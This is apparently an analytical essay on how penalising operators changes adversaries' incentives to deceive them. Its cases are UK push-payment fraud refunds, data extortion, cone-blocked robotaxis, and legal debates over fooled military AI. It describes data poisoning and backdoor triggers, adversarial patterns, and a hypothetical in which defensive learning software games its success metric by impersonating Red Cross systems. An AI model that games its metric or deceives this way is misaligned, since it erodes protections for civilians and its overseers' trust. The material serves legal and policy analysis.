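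Another possible explanation is harder to rule out. A law that took effect on 30 October 2024, three weeks after the reimbursement rule, gave firms more time to hold suspicious payments. That could have reduced fraud by itself, although a firm that doesn't pay for scams has little reason to annoy customers by delaying their payments. Software that checks whether the recipient's name matches the account also became more widespread, but this probably mattered less because the largest banks began introducing it in 2020.

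Fraud might have risen without the rule, because online payments were growing and fraudsters were getting better AI tools. If so, the 21% understates the rule's effect.

### Conflicting figures

The banks' own figures seem to show the opposite. Losses to authorised push payment (APP) fraud rose 19% to £576.4 million in 2025, the highest since 2021, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*, which used figures from the trade association UK Finance.

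Both sets of figures can be right. UK Finance counts a scam when the firm closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counted it when the victim sent the money. Because victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, many of the losses in the 2025 total probably date from before the rule. UK Finance's figures also include businesses and payments abroad.

This explanation fits more recent figures less well. In the first half of 2026, APP losses rose another 22% year on year to £316 million, and cases rose 25% to 138,345, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). About 69% of those cases were purchase scams, in which victims pay for goods that never arrive. Victims usually notice this fairly soon, so a backlog of old investment scams can't easily account for the extra cases.

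The regulator's count is narrower because it includes only claims the rule covers. The PSR (2026) recorded about 58,400 qualifying claims in the first quarter of 2026, 5% more than in the previous quarter but 6% fewer than in the third quarter of 2025. So the number of covered scams looks roughly flat while the wider total grows, as one would expect if much of the growth is in scams the rule leaves out. But first-quarter refunds came to £72.6 million, the most since the rule began and well above the average of £59 million in the previous three quarters, so some of the first-year fall may have been temporary.

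### Where the fraud went

A fraudster doesn't care who bears the loss, so *w* is zero in the earlier break-even condition. A penalty on the bank can therefore discourage the fraudster only by making scams less likely to work, and the fraudster can still try something else.

Losses to scams involving payments abroad were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then nearly tripled. If all of the £39 million increase came from fraudsters avoiding the rule, it would offset a little over half of the £73 million saving. Scams within a single bank also multiplied, though most were small. Losses to scams involving cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025. But they were growing before the regulator finalized the rule and have fallen slightly since it took effect, so the rule does not explain the rise well.

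Fraudsters respond to defenses. Balasubramaniam and colleagues, cited by Frontier Economics, studied 1.19 million posts from underground forums and found more discussion of ways around anti-fraud technologies after firms deployed them. One payment firm said that fraudsters adapt to a new control "within a couple of days".

Fraudsters also seem to have moved to smaller sums. The number of scam payments rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mostly in low-value scams, and some evidence suggests that fraudsters were asking victims for several small payments instead of one large one. A firm whose liability grows with the amount stolen has most to gain from stopping large payments, and small ones rarely look unusual. One firm described its prevention of small, single-payment scams as "almost non-existent".

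The overall benefit is therefore hard to estimate. Firms spent an extra £44–56 million a year on prevention, claims handling and paperwork, which reduces the £73 million saving to a net gain of £17–29 million. When Frontier Economics also added £18 million for slow-reported scams that the rule may have prevented and subtracted the whole £39 million increase in scams abroad, the result ranged from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. It still thinks the rule was probably worthwhile, because fraud would otherwise have grown.

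### Genuine payments that banks stopped

Under the rule, a firm pays when it lets a scam through but not when it stops an honest payment, so firms can be expected to stop more of both. Firms say they have done so, and one told Frontier Economics that it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before."

Nobody knows how many of those payments were genuine. Firms supplied no comparable data on how often they hold payments or how often their suspicions are wrong. Britain therefore has quarterly statistics on the error its rule penalizes, but none on genuine payments held by mistake. Before the rule took effect, the PSR estimated that extra friction and delay would cost customers £6–25 million a year. Subtracting that from the simpler net gain of £17–29 million would give a result between a loss of £8 million and a gain of £23 million.

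The scattered evidence is mixed. One company that handles online payments directly from bank accounts said the share of customers who completed a payment fell by about 10 percentage points after one bank began asking first-time payers to use a card reader. But the number of transfers over Britain's main instant payment system grew by 12% in the rule's first year, and the financial ombudsman received relatively few complaints about delays. One firm said it held more payments at first but now stops fewer genuine ones.

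Wrongly frozen accounts may be a bigger problem than delayed payments. Because the receiving firm now pays half of each refund, it has a reason to close any account that looks like a fraudster's. An honest customer who can't easily get to a branch could then be left without money.

Banks can also check before they act by calling the customer, but the fraudster has already deceived the customer. Staff describe convincing the customer of this as "breaking the spell". It can take several calls, some of them hours long, and some customers still insist on paying. From a call, the bank learns only what the customer mistakenly believes, whereas the army in the earlier model could stop a vehicle and see who was really inside.

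### Customers who pretend to be victims

The refund also creates a new reason to deceive: because banks must now reimburse scam victims, a customer can profit by pretending to be one. Suppose a customer sends £1,000 to a friend and falsely reports a scam. If the bank believes the story, the customer gets back at least £900 and the friend still has the £1,000. Here the bank's loss is the adversary's gain, so *w* is close to 1, and a more generous refund makes the trick more attractive.

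So far, firms have rejected only 0.5% of claims by value and 0.2% by number as false. Suspected false claims rose from 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter, although their total value rose only from £2.4 million to £2.8 million. Frontier Economics found that medium and large firms outside the old voluntary code accounted for the whole increase. These firms had refunded little before the rule, so a false claim at one of them had seldom been worth making.

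It is uncertain how many false claims firms miss. One firm said that a first false claim is "highly likely to be refunded" because the deadlines are so tight. Consumer groups reply that firms can pause the deadline, for up to 35 business days in all, and that any firm that doesn't may have a weak case.

False claims probably stay rare because they are risky for the person making them. A scammer can work from abroad under an invented name, but a false claimant has to use a real account and may have to agree to a police report. In the break-even condition, *c* and *w* are both high.

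Some payment firms had also feared that honest customers would become careless. They now complain that buyers have no reason to check a stranger selling trainers online. The data don't show such a change, though they couldn't show a small one. Firms rejected about 3% of claims for lack of care in the first 18 months, according to the PSR, and the share has recently been falling. No comparable figures exist from before the rule, and some firms find the standard of care too hard to apply. But in a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers had heard of the rule, and people are unlikely to take risks because of a refund they don't know about.

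### The American chip-card shift

Research by the Kansas City Fed (2025), one of the US central bank's regional banks, suggests that the common view that America's move to chip cards pushed fraud online is too simple, at least for debit cards.

Before October 2015, the bank that issued a card generally took the loss when somebody used a counterfeit copy in a shop. The Kansas City Fed explains that the card networks then moved that loss to merchants without chip-reading terminals. An American merchant could therefore avoid liability by installing one known device, while under the British rule a bank pays for most scams however good its software is.

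Counterfeit fraud on *single-message networks*, which authorize and settle a debit payment in one step, rose from 3.2 cents per $100 spent in 2015 to 4.4 cents in 2017, then fell to 1.7 cents by 2021. The rate on *dual-message networks*, which authorize first and settle later, hasn't declined since the shift.

The Kansas City Fed found that on single-message networks, the rate of online and other remote fraud rose from 2.1 cents per $100 in 2013 to 8.5 cents in 2015. It rose by less than 3 cents over the next two years and fell in the two after that. If the shift had pushed fraudsters online, most of the rise should have come after 2015. A counterfeiter has no reason to give up a working method two years early, so something else probably caused most of the increase. The briefing suggests that fraudsters had little incentive to move, which fits the slow decline of fraud in shops, where counterfeit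 cards evidently still worked.

Other countries did see a clear rise in the rate of remote fraud after they adopted chips, so displacement may depend on how thoroughly the new defense closes off the old method. The results also depend on whether researchers measure the amount of fraud or the rate, because online shopping was growing quickly and the amount of online fraud could rise even if each purchase was no riskier. The same caution applies to scams in which British consumers sent money abroad. Frontier Economics could measure only the amount lost, because it had no reliable figures for the total consumers sent overseas.

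### Extortion over stolen data

Unlike scammers, extortionists who steal data can profit from the penalty an operator faces by charging the operator to keep the theft quiet. The gang mentioned earlier, AlphV (also called BlackCat), reported its victim MeridianLink, a California company that makes software for lenders, to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in November 2023. It accused MeridianLink of missing the deadline to disclose the theft.

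The gang was wrong about the SEC's disclosure rule, which did not take effect until 18 December. The rule gives companies four *business* days from when they decide that an incident is material (important to investors), not from the break-in. Nothing suggests that the SEC penalized MeridianLink. AlphV may have wanted the headlines more than an investigation, since future victims could see from them what might happen.

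Legal exposure can give a company a reason to pay attackers to keep quiet, as Uber's case shows. In 2016 two hackers stole data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers and demanded money. The US Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000, had them sign nondisclosure agreements and told neither the regulator nor the public for a year. It later paid $148 million to settle with the US states, and in 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing the federal investigation and concealing a crime.

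The hackers could benefit from the investigation without knowing about it. But they collected less than a thousandth of what the settlement cost Uber, so a large penalty doesn't always lead to a large ransom.

The conviction may have made it harder for extortionists to sell their silence. Suppose a breach costs a company 10 if it reports the theft, and 30 if it hides the theft and somebody finds out. If the chance of discovery is one half, hiding it costs 15 on average, before any ransom. A company that worries only about the penalty should then report the breach and pay the extortionist nothing. It has a reason to pay for silence only if the chance of discovery is below one third, or if it also fears the publicity.

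There seems to be no good evidence on whether penalties raise the number of attacks or the size of ransoms. The survey of security and IT professionals described earlier counted threats of regulatory complaints, not their effects. Attack counts are also hard to use, because a law that makes companies report breaches raises the count even if the number of attacks stays the same. Europe's data protection fines began in 2018, shortly before gangs widely took up stealing data as well as locking it, so a simple before-and-after comparison couldn't separate the effect of the fines from that of the new tactic.

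American totals don't show an obvious increase either. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, initially estimated that ransomware payments fell from about $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024, the first full year of the SEC rule. But police had disrupted two of the largest gangs, including AlphV, and that disruption could easily have hidden a modest effect of the rule. A better test would compare ransoms paid by similar companies that face heavier and lighter penalties, but nobody appears to have published one.

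### Driverless cars that stop

Unlike the British banks, operators of driverless cars lose more from mistaken action than from mistaken inaction. Hitting somebody can end a company's business, while an unnecessary stop mostly annoys the people behind the car.

In Adam Millard-Ball's 2018 model, a pedestrian and a driver meet at a crosswalk. Each wants to go first, but a collision would be bad for the driver and far worse for the pedestrian, so either may give way. With human drivers, the pedestrian often waits because the driver might be drunk, distracted or rude.

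Suppose that a pedestrian gains 1 by crossing at once and loses 1,000 if hit. Crossing is worthwhile only if the chance that the driver fails to stop is below about one in 1,000. The pedestrian therefore waits if one human driver in 100 would fail to stop, but crosses if only one driverless car in 100,000 would. Millard-Ball concluded that city centers might become friendlier to pedestrians, and that slow progress through crowds might put passengers off driverless cars.

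No good data show whether pedestrians step out more often in front of driverless cars, but people have deliberately exploited the cars' caution. In July 2023 a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel discovered that placing a traffic cone on a driverless car's hood would immobilize it until somebody removed the cone. The group posted videos and invited others to try this on cars run by Cruise and Waymo. The car's software treats the cone, a simple false signal, as a reason not to move.

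The protesters wanted to influence a vote by state regulators, but on 10 August the regulators allowed both companies to charge for rides throughout the city at any hour. They did so despite complaints from the fire department, which had counted 55 cases that year of driverless cars getting in its way. Those incidents were ordinary malfunctions, so the cars were already making the error that the protesters provoked.

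The penalty for hurting somebody was much heavier. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, in part because, it said, the company had withheld information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Pulling over was meant to be the safe response, so even when a rule requires a car to act safely, its designers still have to work out which action is safe.

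Other attacks involved no deception. Police in Chandler, Arizona, recorded 21 cases of people harassing Waymo's test vans in the two years to late 2018, including slashed tires and a man who pointed a gun. A crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown burned an empty Waymo car in February 2024, and people burned several more during protests in Los Angeles in June 2025. The cars' caution may have made them easier targets, since a human driver might have edged away from a crowd, but people burn ordinary cars too. We can infer little from these incidents about how often attacks happen, because Waymo gave more than four million rides in 2024 alone.

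### Who gains when the operator pays

The adversaries in these cases differ mainly in whether they want the operator to lose.

| Adversary | What the operator pays for | Does the adversary gain from that cost? | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scammer | Letting a scam payment through | No | Covered scams fell in the first year; some others rose |
| False victim | Refunds to victims | Yes, by receiving the refund | More suspected cases at some firms; few confirmed |
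| Data extortionist | Weak security or late disclosure | Yes, by selling silence | Documented threats; no measured effect on attacks |
| Protester with a cone | Mainly collisions | Possibly, if the company looks bad | Cars immobilized; no reliable counts |

The British figures fit the prediction that penalizing the operator reduces deception when the operator can improve its defenses and the adversary doesn't value the operator's loss. They fit less well with the fear that any reward for fooling an operator will attract many false claims. Perhaps few people are willing to risk their own names, just as too few enemy units could fake a medical sign in the earlier game.

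The wording of a rule could quickly change the incentive to fool driverless cars. When a protester immobilizes a car today, the company loses some time and suffers a little embarrassment. If the city fined the company $1,000 for every blocked street, anyone with a traffic cone could trigger that fine. If the fine applied only when the company left a car in the road for more than, say, ten minutes, the company would still have a reason to send help quickly, but a protester could no longer trigger the fine just by putting down a cone.

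## Legal arguments over military AI that is fooled

When an enemy tricks an army's AI weapon into killing civilians, lawyers disagree about which side carried out the attack. The answer affects incentives because the attacking side has to verify its targets, weigh the likely harm to civilians and take precautions to reduce it. If each side can plausibly call the other the attacker, perhaps neither will do these things.

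Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, tried to settle the question in advance. The article covers adversarial inputs, which an adversary can use without any access to the system, and *poisoning*, which means tampering with the examples a system learns from. Poisoning can create a *backdoor*, which leaves the system working normally until a trigger chosen by the adversary appears. In one experiment, a single added pixel made a poisoned program read any digit as an 8. Military developers are exposed to poisoning partly because labeled pictures of military vehicles are scarce, and the Pentagon has used gig workers to label data for drones.

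Most of this debate rests on hypothetical scenarios and laboratory demonstrations, with few confirmed battlefield cases. In 2017, MIT researchers 3D-printed a turtle that Google's image classifier labeled a rifle with around 90% certainty. In 2019, the Chinese company Tencent altered the picture on a roadside screen so that passing Teslas switched on their windshield wipers. *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Kwik, Lieber Institute, 2024) describes a similar contest in Ukraine, fought by simpler means. Ukraine built acoustic sensors to find low-flying Russian drones, Russia muffled the drones, and Ukraine adjusted its detection software.

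### Tricks that depend on legal duties

Kwik sorts these tricks by what the adversary wants. It may want the system to attack the deployer's own forces, and so make friendly tanks register as enemy ones, or it may want the system to kill civilians. It may not care what the system shoots, as long as the shots miss its own troops. Britain did something similar in the Second World War, when it fed Germany false intelligence that led German forces to bomb civilian neighborhoods by mistake. An adversary may also want to hide its forces, perhaps with sunglasses that make soldiers register as civilians. Or it may want to make the system less accurate in general, which is easier than causing a particular mistake.

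Tricking a system into killing civilians brings an adversary little direct military gain, but the adversary benefits when the outcry forces the deployer to withdraw a whole fleet of working weapons or turns local people against the deployer. Degrading a system's overall performance can also take it out of use, because a commander who no longer trusts it to tell soldiers from civilians may be unable to use it lawfully. Both tactics would achieve less against an army that didn't care about the law or its reputation, because that army would keep using the system.

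An adversary can also shield its forces by making an AI system detect civilians who aren't there. In the earlier example of human shields, defenders needed ten people to protect a target, or 20 if the commander counted each life as one half. Defenders who can put a pattern on the roof that registers as civilians need no real people, and they could probably simulate 20 as easily as ten. A second look by a person or a different kind of sensor might work better than discounting lives.

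Kwik's first instinct is that this trick is not human shielding, because it puts no civilian in danger. It resembles spreading a rumor that families live next to an arms depot. Kwik accepts that others could reasonably disagree. If the trick is a lawful ruse, the adversary has no legal reason to avoid it, even though commanders who discover a few such tricks may start to doubt reports of real civilians.

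### Which side is the attacker

Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". Lawyers increasingly count an act as violent if its effects are violent, so fooling a military AI with a sticker or a tampered dataset can be an attack. If it isn't an attack, it is usually a lawful countermeasure, like a smokescreen. Whoever uses it must still take constant care to spare civilians, but doesn't have to work out whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

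Kwik compares three ways of deciding who has the attacker's duties:

- Rule 45 of the *Oslo Manual*, a 2020 guide to the law of war by a group of experts, deals with hackers who take over a weapon. A hacker with only partial control is responsible for the consequences if they knowingly direct the weapon at targets of their choice, or intend it to hit civilians or strike indiscriminately. If they merely foresee indiscriminate strikes, they may breach their general duties of care, but on Kwik's reading the deployer remains the attacker.
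- William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, describes a *parry*, in which a defender deflects violence from its intended target without trying to use the weapon as their own. A defender who parries does not take on an attacker's duties.
- Kwik's own test asks whether the adversary could foresee that the trick would lead to violence. If so, the adversary has an attacker's duties even without wanting anyone to get hurt. Kwik argues that this is needed because even a careful deployer often can't detect such a trick until it works.

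In Kwik's fictional example from the Lieber Institute article, an army called Alpha occupies a town. Its enemy, Beta, hands out turtle figurines at the market. Alpha's automated sentry guns mistake the figurines for rifles and kill dozens of villagers on their way home. The press coverage forces Alpha to withdraw the guns, and investigators discover what Beta did only weeks later.

Under all three approaches, Beta is the attacker, because Beta chose the victims and wanted the guns to kill them. The approaches give different results if Beta has a different purpose. Suppose Beta only wants to get a column of troops past the guns, and scatters the turtles around town to make the guns waste ammunition on them. Beta expects some villagers to pick up the turtles.

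| What Beta does | *Oslo Manual* | Boothby's parry | Kwik's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands out turtles so that the guns kill villagers | Beta is the attacker | Beta | Beta |
| Scatters turtles to divert fire, expecting some villagers to die | Alpha, unless Beta intends indiscriminate fire | Probably Alpha | Beta |
| Poisons the guns' training data without knowing where Alpha will use them | Probably Alpha | Probably Alpha | Probably Alpha |

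In the second case, Kwik's test, unlike the other approaches, requires Beta to compare the expected deaths with the military advantage and reduce the danger if it can, perhaps by waiting until the streets are empty. This seems better for the villagers, who are in the same danger whatever Beta hopes will happen to them.

It may be hard to prove what Beta knew. Kwik suggests inferring it from the technique, since someone who uses a backdoor controls the system so closely that they almost certainly intended the result. But usually only the deployer can examine its own system, and if its guns killed civilians through an ordinary malfunction, it would have a strong motive to blame sabotage. Outsiders would need to see the records to check such a claim.

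Foreseeability also becomes a less useful test as more of the conflict is automated. Kwik concedes that it may give no definite answer when an adversary inserts false messages into a drone swarm whose collective behavior neither side can predict. In *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?*, Boothby asks whether it matters if a defensive AI system interferes with a weapon that chose its own target and causes it to attack civilians. It is unclear whose intentions a court would examine.

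Another gap arises when the civilians live on the adversary's own side. In *Scenario 27*, a legal exercise from CCDCOE, NATO's cyber defense center, State A launches a missile at what it believes is a military target in State B, but the missile is actually heading for a civilian neighborhood. State B also thinks the missile will hit a military target, so its hackers steer it slightly, toward the same neighborhood, to accuse State A of a war crime.

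This is provoked harm, but according to the exercise it is not an "attack" by State B, because State B directed the missile at people under its own control instead of at its adversary. State B has violated those people's right to life under human rights law. State A may escape responsibility for failing to check its target, on the view that failing to take precautions counts only if it causes the harm.

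By this reasoning, it matters that Alpha controlled the town in the turtle story. If Beta had handed out the turtles in a town it held itself, within range of Alpha's drones, it might not have "attacked" anyone. That result would be awkward, because a group that wants to provoke an outcry will often find it easiest to endanger civilians in its own territory.

### Duties that survive the enemy's breach

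Alpha keeps its duties to civilians even if Beta is the attacker, as it would if Beta used human shields. Lawyers call this *non-reciprocity*. Alpha must keep monitoring its guns, intervene if they become dangerous and make them harder to fool. Kwik limits this responsibility to tricks that Alpha could foresee and identify. The CCDCOE exercise suggests that the existing duty to take feasible precautions could also require armies to protect a missile's controls from hackers, although states have not explicitly endorsed this reading.

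Non-reciprocity makes some deceptions more useful. An enemy that disguises a launcher as an ambulance knows that the other side must still spare ambulances, so it can reuse the disguise. The trick would be less useful if the first fake released the other side from this duty. But patients and medics would then suffer, and a commander willing to abuse the red cross might not care much about them.

Ending non-reciprocity would not clearly discourage provoked harm either. An army that no longer had to take care would be easier to provoke into killing civilians. It would face less legal blame for doing so, but legal blame is only part of what the adversary wants. In the turtle story, Alpha withdraws its guns because of the press, before anyone has established whether it broke the law. Changing the law would therefore change only part of the penalty *L* in the earlier break-even formula.

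### The compliance paradox

In their Lieber Institute article about the false medical convoy, White, Kwik and Velenczei describe a *compliance paradox*. The more faithfully an army designs its systems to respect protected status, the more an enemy can gain by faking that status. The same happens in the earlier game of true and false signs.

White and colleagues think that automation could make this worse. Human perfidy requires people willing to carry it out, whereas an army can copy a successful spoofing technique across a fleet. In some versions of the game, it was safe to honor the sign because mimics were scarce, but that scarcity may not last. Machines can be exploited even though they don't feel pity for a wounded soldier. A system that applies a rule consistently is predictable, so an enemy can probe it to find out exactly what makes it hold fire.

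The paradox is strongest when a system relies on the signal alone. An automated system could delay a strike while another sensor inspects the convoy, much as submarine captains could search a hospital ship. The delay could protect real medics, and the inspection could give impostors less time to get close. This is harder when the convoy needs only a few minutes to release its drones.

White and colleagues worry that if the law allowed people to fake protected status to a machine, states would have a powerful incentive to make their systems ignore protective signals. They therefore want lawyers to treat such tricks as perfidy. This would help to the extent that enemies fear punishment or care about the law. But it wouldn't make systems harder to fool, and White and colleagues also want armies to design systems that resist exploitation.

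### Can anyone deceive a machine?

The definition of perfidy in Article 37 refers to an adversary's "confidence" in a legal protection. *Perfidy in Cyberspace* (Price, 2020), by a US Marine Corps lawyer, argues that only a human can have this confidence. Price's first example is an attack on officials with internet-connected pacemakers. The enemy disguises malware as an update from the manufacturer, the pacemakers install it automatically, and some of the officials die. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential guide to the law of cyber operations, reports that its experts disagreed about such a case. Most thought it was perfidy, but a minority replied that "confidence presupposes human involvement".

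Price agrees with the minority, noting that the treaty refers to what an adversary believes, and that both American law and the International Criminal Court's definition of the crime refer to deceiving "persons". A pacemaker installs any update that meets the conditions in its program, without deciding that the law protects the update. Price also thinks a wider ban would be unworkable, because most of the internet is civilian and malware has to blend in with the ordinary code around it. In Price's view, armies should guard their own software as they guard their passwords, which an enemy may lawfully use.

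The strongest objection, as Price acknowledges, is that the distinction can look arbitrary. Suppose one pacemaker installs updates automatically and another installs them only after its owner approves them on a phone. The same malware kills both owners, but on Price's view the attacker has committed perfidy only against the second. Price replies that the law often draws arbitrary lines, and that the ban on perfidy exists to preserve trust between people.

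In 2024, Kwik also preferred to say that machines can't be fooled, since they only execute their programming. The case for perfidy would be stronger if a false classification persuaded a human operator to cancel a strike. In a June 2026 article, Kwik, White and Velenczei instead treat reliance functionally, so what matters is whether the false signal leads a person or machine to hold back as the law requires. On this view, Article 37 already covers deliberate deception of one AI system by another. They don't explain how this fits with Kwik's earlier preference, and the difference may reflect a change of mind or a compromise between co-authors.

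The functional view seems more convincing for weapons. A commander who loses soldiers to a fake ambulance will become more suspicious of ambulances whether a sentry or a computer let it through. Price's concern about ordinary malware is reasonable, but White and colleagues' narrow definition largely avoids it. Under it, the deceiver must deliberately simulate protected status, cause the enemy's system to hold back, and exploit that restraint to harm people. Most malware that imitates civilian code isn't designed to trigger a legal duty to spare it.

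The disagreement also matters less when the adversary uses a recognized emblem or signal, because the separate ban on misusing these doesn't require anyone to be harmed. That ban is harder to apply to a pattern that people can't see. Price suggests extending it to images meant to look like an emblem to a machine, partly because soldiers wearing such patterns might otherwise push armies to abandon careful targeting systems or lower their standards. This change would avoid the argument about machine confidence, but it would not cover soldiers whom a machine classifies as ordinary civilians, since civilians have no emblem.

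It also wouldn't settle what happens when an adversary doesn't know why a trick works. Beta's technicians might try hundreds of patterns until Alpha's tank stops shooting at their soldiers. The technicians can't see the tank's internal labels, so they may not know that it has classified the soldiers as Red Cross staff. Kwik notes that an intention to abuse the law would be easier to show if they had sought that label on purpose. A rule based on intent could therefore encourage technicians not to find out why a pattern works.

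Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis (2015), in *Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict*, considered a similar problem with underwater drones that look like fish. They suggested asking whether the operator deliberately invited the enemy to trust in a protected status or merely exploited the enemy's failure to notice a threat. Disguising a drone as a fish seems closer to camouflage. A pattern that makes a tank's software overlook a soldier could also be camouflage, but that is harder to argue once the pattern's designers learn that it works by imitating the Red Cross emblem.

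### Defensive software that poses as the Red Cross

The deployer's own software might also learn to abuse an emblem. Kwik and Adriaan Wiese raise this possibility in the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), using the example of software that defends a military network and learns by trial and error to reduce the number of successful cyberattacks. The software might find in its data that attackers tend to leave Red Cross systems alone. If it can already create decoys, it could make the military network look like one of those systems without being told to.

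This would probably not be perfidy, which requires an intention to deceive and harm to an enemy. But Kwik and Wiese think it could violate the ban on misusing emblems, even if the operators never foresaw it and even if it deceived only another machine. Posing as an ordinary civilian network for purely defensive reasons seems to be allowed. Lawyers disagree about whether an internet address or other digital identifier counts as an emblem.

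Kwik and Wiese describe a hypothetical risk that is directly relevant to robustness requirements. If a regulator or an army judges defensive software only by how few attacks succeed, impersonating the Red Cross will improve the software's score. The deception works only against opponents who respect the Red Cross, and each opponent who discovers it has less reason to respect the Red Cross in future. Kwik and Wiese suggest training the software further so that it learns which signs, domains and addresses it must not imitate, although they expect this to be technically difficult. A test could also penalize any use of a protected identity, even if it stops an attack.

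### Should weapons have to recognize emblems?

A 2026 proposal in Just Security would require American targeting software to pass a test showing that it doesn't recommend strikes when a protected emblem is present. Commanders would have to confirm before deployment that a system could also account for local aid organizations, many of which use their own logos. The International Committee of the Red Cross would help set standards for the training data, and Congress would require the Pentagon to disclose when targeting algorithms were involved in harming civilians.

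An obvious objection to requiring software to withhold its recommendation whenever it detects a protective emblem is that enemies would paint red crosses on their launchers. Just Security replies that an enemy's crime doesn't remove the duty to protect civilians. This is a good legal answer, but it doesn't address the incentive, because anyone could still trigger the rule by painting on an emblem. The danger is smaller if a person can investigate and override the software, and much greater if the army treats a withheld recommendation as final.

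In *AI in Weapons*, Scholz and Galliott had earlier proposed a more limited role for AI. Humans would choose the target, and the weapon's software could intervene only to call off the strike if it unexpectedly detected a protected symbol, a protected location or a sign of surrender. They call this *minimally-just AI*, in contrast to systems that try to reason about everything the laws of war permit.

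The software's main advantage is that it can only avert strikes, so an adversary who fools it can cause mistaken restraint but can't make it select a new victim. Painting over a real red cross might stop the software from averting a strike, but only one that humans had already ordered by mistake. The software could still make things worse if commanders became careless because they expected it to catch their errors.

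Scholz and Galliott offer several replies to the objection about false emblems. Armies could ask the Red Cross whether a marked site was genuine, and surveillance could look for emblems that had suddenly appeared. More importantly, the weapon would react only to *unexpected* emblems. If commanders had already established that a marked hospital was really an arms depot, they could set the weapon to treat the emblem as expected and strike anyway. A false emblem would then delay a strike rather than prevent it. This makes it much less useful for protecting a building, but the false medical convoy needed only a short delay.

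Scholz and Galliott are also less worried than many researchers about patterns that fool image recognition. In one experiment, software consistently misread altered stop signs as speed limit signs, but another team found that the same trick failed against software that first had to locate the sign in a wider scene. Scholz and Galliott concede that this needs more research. They want developers to share their code and data so that others can find and fix weaknesses, and so that poorer countries can use the technology. Sharing would also let enemies practice against the same software, so it would help most if armies installed the fixes quickly.

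There is better evidence that armies overlook real protected sites than that enemies fool AI with false ones. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of more than 2,000 civilian casualty incidents, most of which resulted from human error. American forces struck a hospital in Afghanistan in 2015, and a Saudi-led coalition struck several in Yemen, even though the hospitals had reported their locations and were on no-strike lists. Software that checked locations before impact might have prevented some of these attacks without needing to recognize an emblem.

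This makes a fairly strong case for some kind of recognition test. Devitt and colleagues point out, however, that a colored emblem may not stand out to an infrared sensor, so software could pass a test on ordinary photographs and still miss a red cross at night. Testers would have to use the weapon's own sensors in realistic conditions. They could also include false emblems and check whether the system flags them for another look, since a test with only real emblems would reward a system for accepting every emblem as real.

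## Proposals for making false signals harder or less rewarding

Testing software on false emblems may help an army catch some of them, but enemies will keep trying as long as deception is worthwhile. In the earlier break-even formula, a trick is worth trying if *p*(*B* + *wL*) is greater than *c*, where *p* is its chance of working, *B* the direct gain, *L* the deployer's penalty, *w* the value of each unit of that penalty to the adversary, and *c* the cost, including any expected punishment. The proposals below are meant to change different terms of this formula.

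### A red cross for computers

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is developing the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM), which marks the servers and networks of hospitals and relief organizations with cryptographic signatures. Unlike a painted red cross, these signatures are practically impossible to forge without the secret key, so ADEM lowers *p* for forgers and raises *c* for anyone who has to steal a key.

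*ADEM Core Specification* (Linker, 2026) describes two kinds of signed file. In an *emblem*, a hospital lists the internet addresses it marks as protected and the dates when the marking is valid. In an *endorsement*, an authority such as a state or a non-governmental organization confirms that the signing key belongs to the hospital and that the hospital may issue emblems. The endorsement can also limit which addresses the hospital may mark. Organizations must record their main keys in public logs, so they can't later deny owning them.

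Before attacking a server, a military hacker looks for an emblem, then checks that it names that server and that its signatures are valid. If a missile unit copies a hospital's emblem, the check fails because the emblem names the wrong address. The system also grades valid emblems, giving the highest grade to those endorsed by an authority the hacker already trusts. Linker strongly recommends rejecting an emblem supported only by a signature from an unknown key.

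*Digital Emblems*, a draft list of requirements (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026), leaves endorsement to states, other parties to a conflict and other bodies competent under international law. *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* (D'Cunha and Vignati, 2026) explains that the ICRC wants no central control, just as no international body approves each painted red cross.

This arrangement lets a medical service mark a new field hospital without asking anyone abroad, but it also lets a dishonest state endorse its own military servers. An enemy might therefore trust only endorsements from neutral parties. Even an honest endorsement confirms only the hospital's general right to use the emblem, so the hospital could still mark a server that also relays artillery orders. ADEM is much better at stopping outsiders from faking the emblem than at stopping authorized users from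 abusing it.

Fainchtein and colleagues also require that attackers can check an emblem without the target noticing. Otherwise a query would warn the target of an attack, and armies would avoid checking. Hospitals that think an emblem is attracting attacks must be able to remove it without leaving any sign that they used it. An impostor could use the same feature to hide evidence of a false emblem, unless somebody had saved a copy of the emblem.

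There is little public evidence on how well ADEM works. Linker's *The digital emblem signaling legal protection in cyberspace* dates ADEM's first test with NATO to a military exercise in 2025. CIOR's *Crossed Swords and AI* (2025), a set of slides from an association of reserve officers, links ADEM to Crossed Swords, an exercise run by NATO's cyber defense center. No results appear to be public. Such an exercise could show whether attackers find and check emblems in time, but not whether a real enemy would respect them.

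According to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*, several national Red Cross societies have also tested the prototype, which the ICRC presented in July 2026. The ICRC's Laurent Gisel told Swissinfo that some people might have feared in 1864 that marked ambulances would attract more attacks, but that "the opposite proved true". But Fainchtein and colleagues warn that showing a digital emblem may sometimes make an attack more likely. Extortionists might use emblems to find organizations that can't do without their data.

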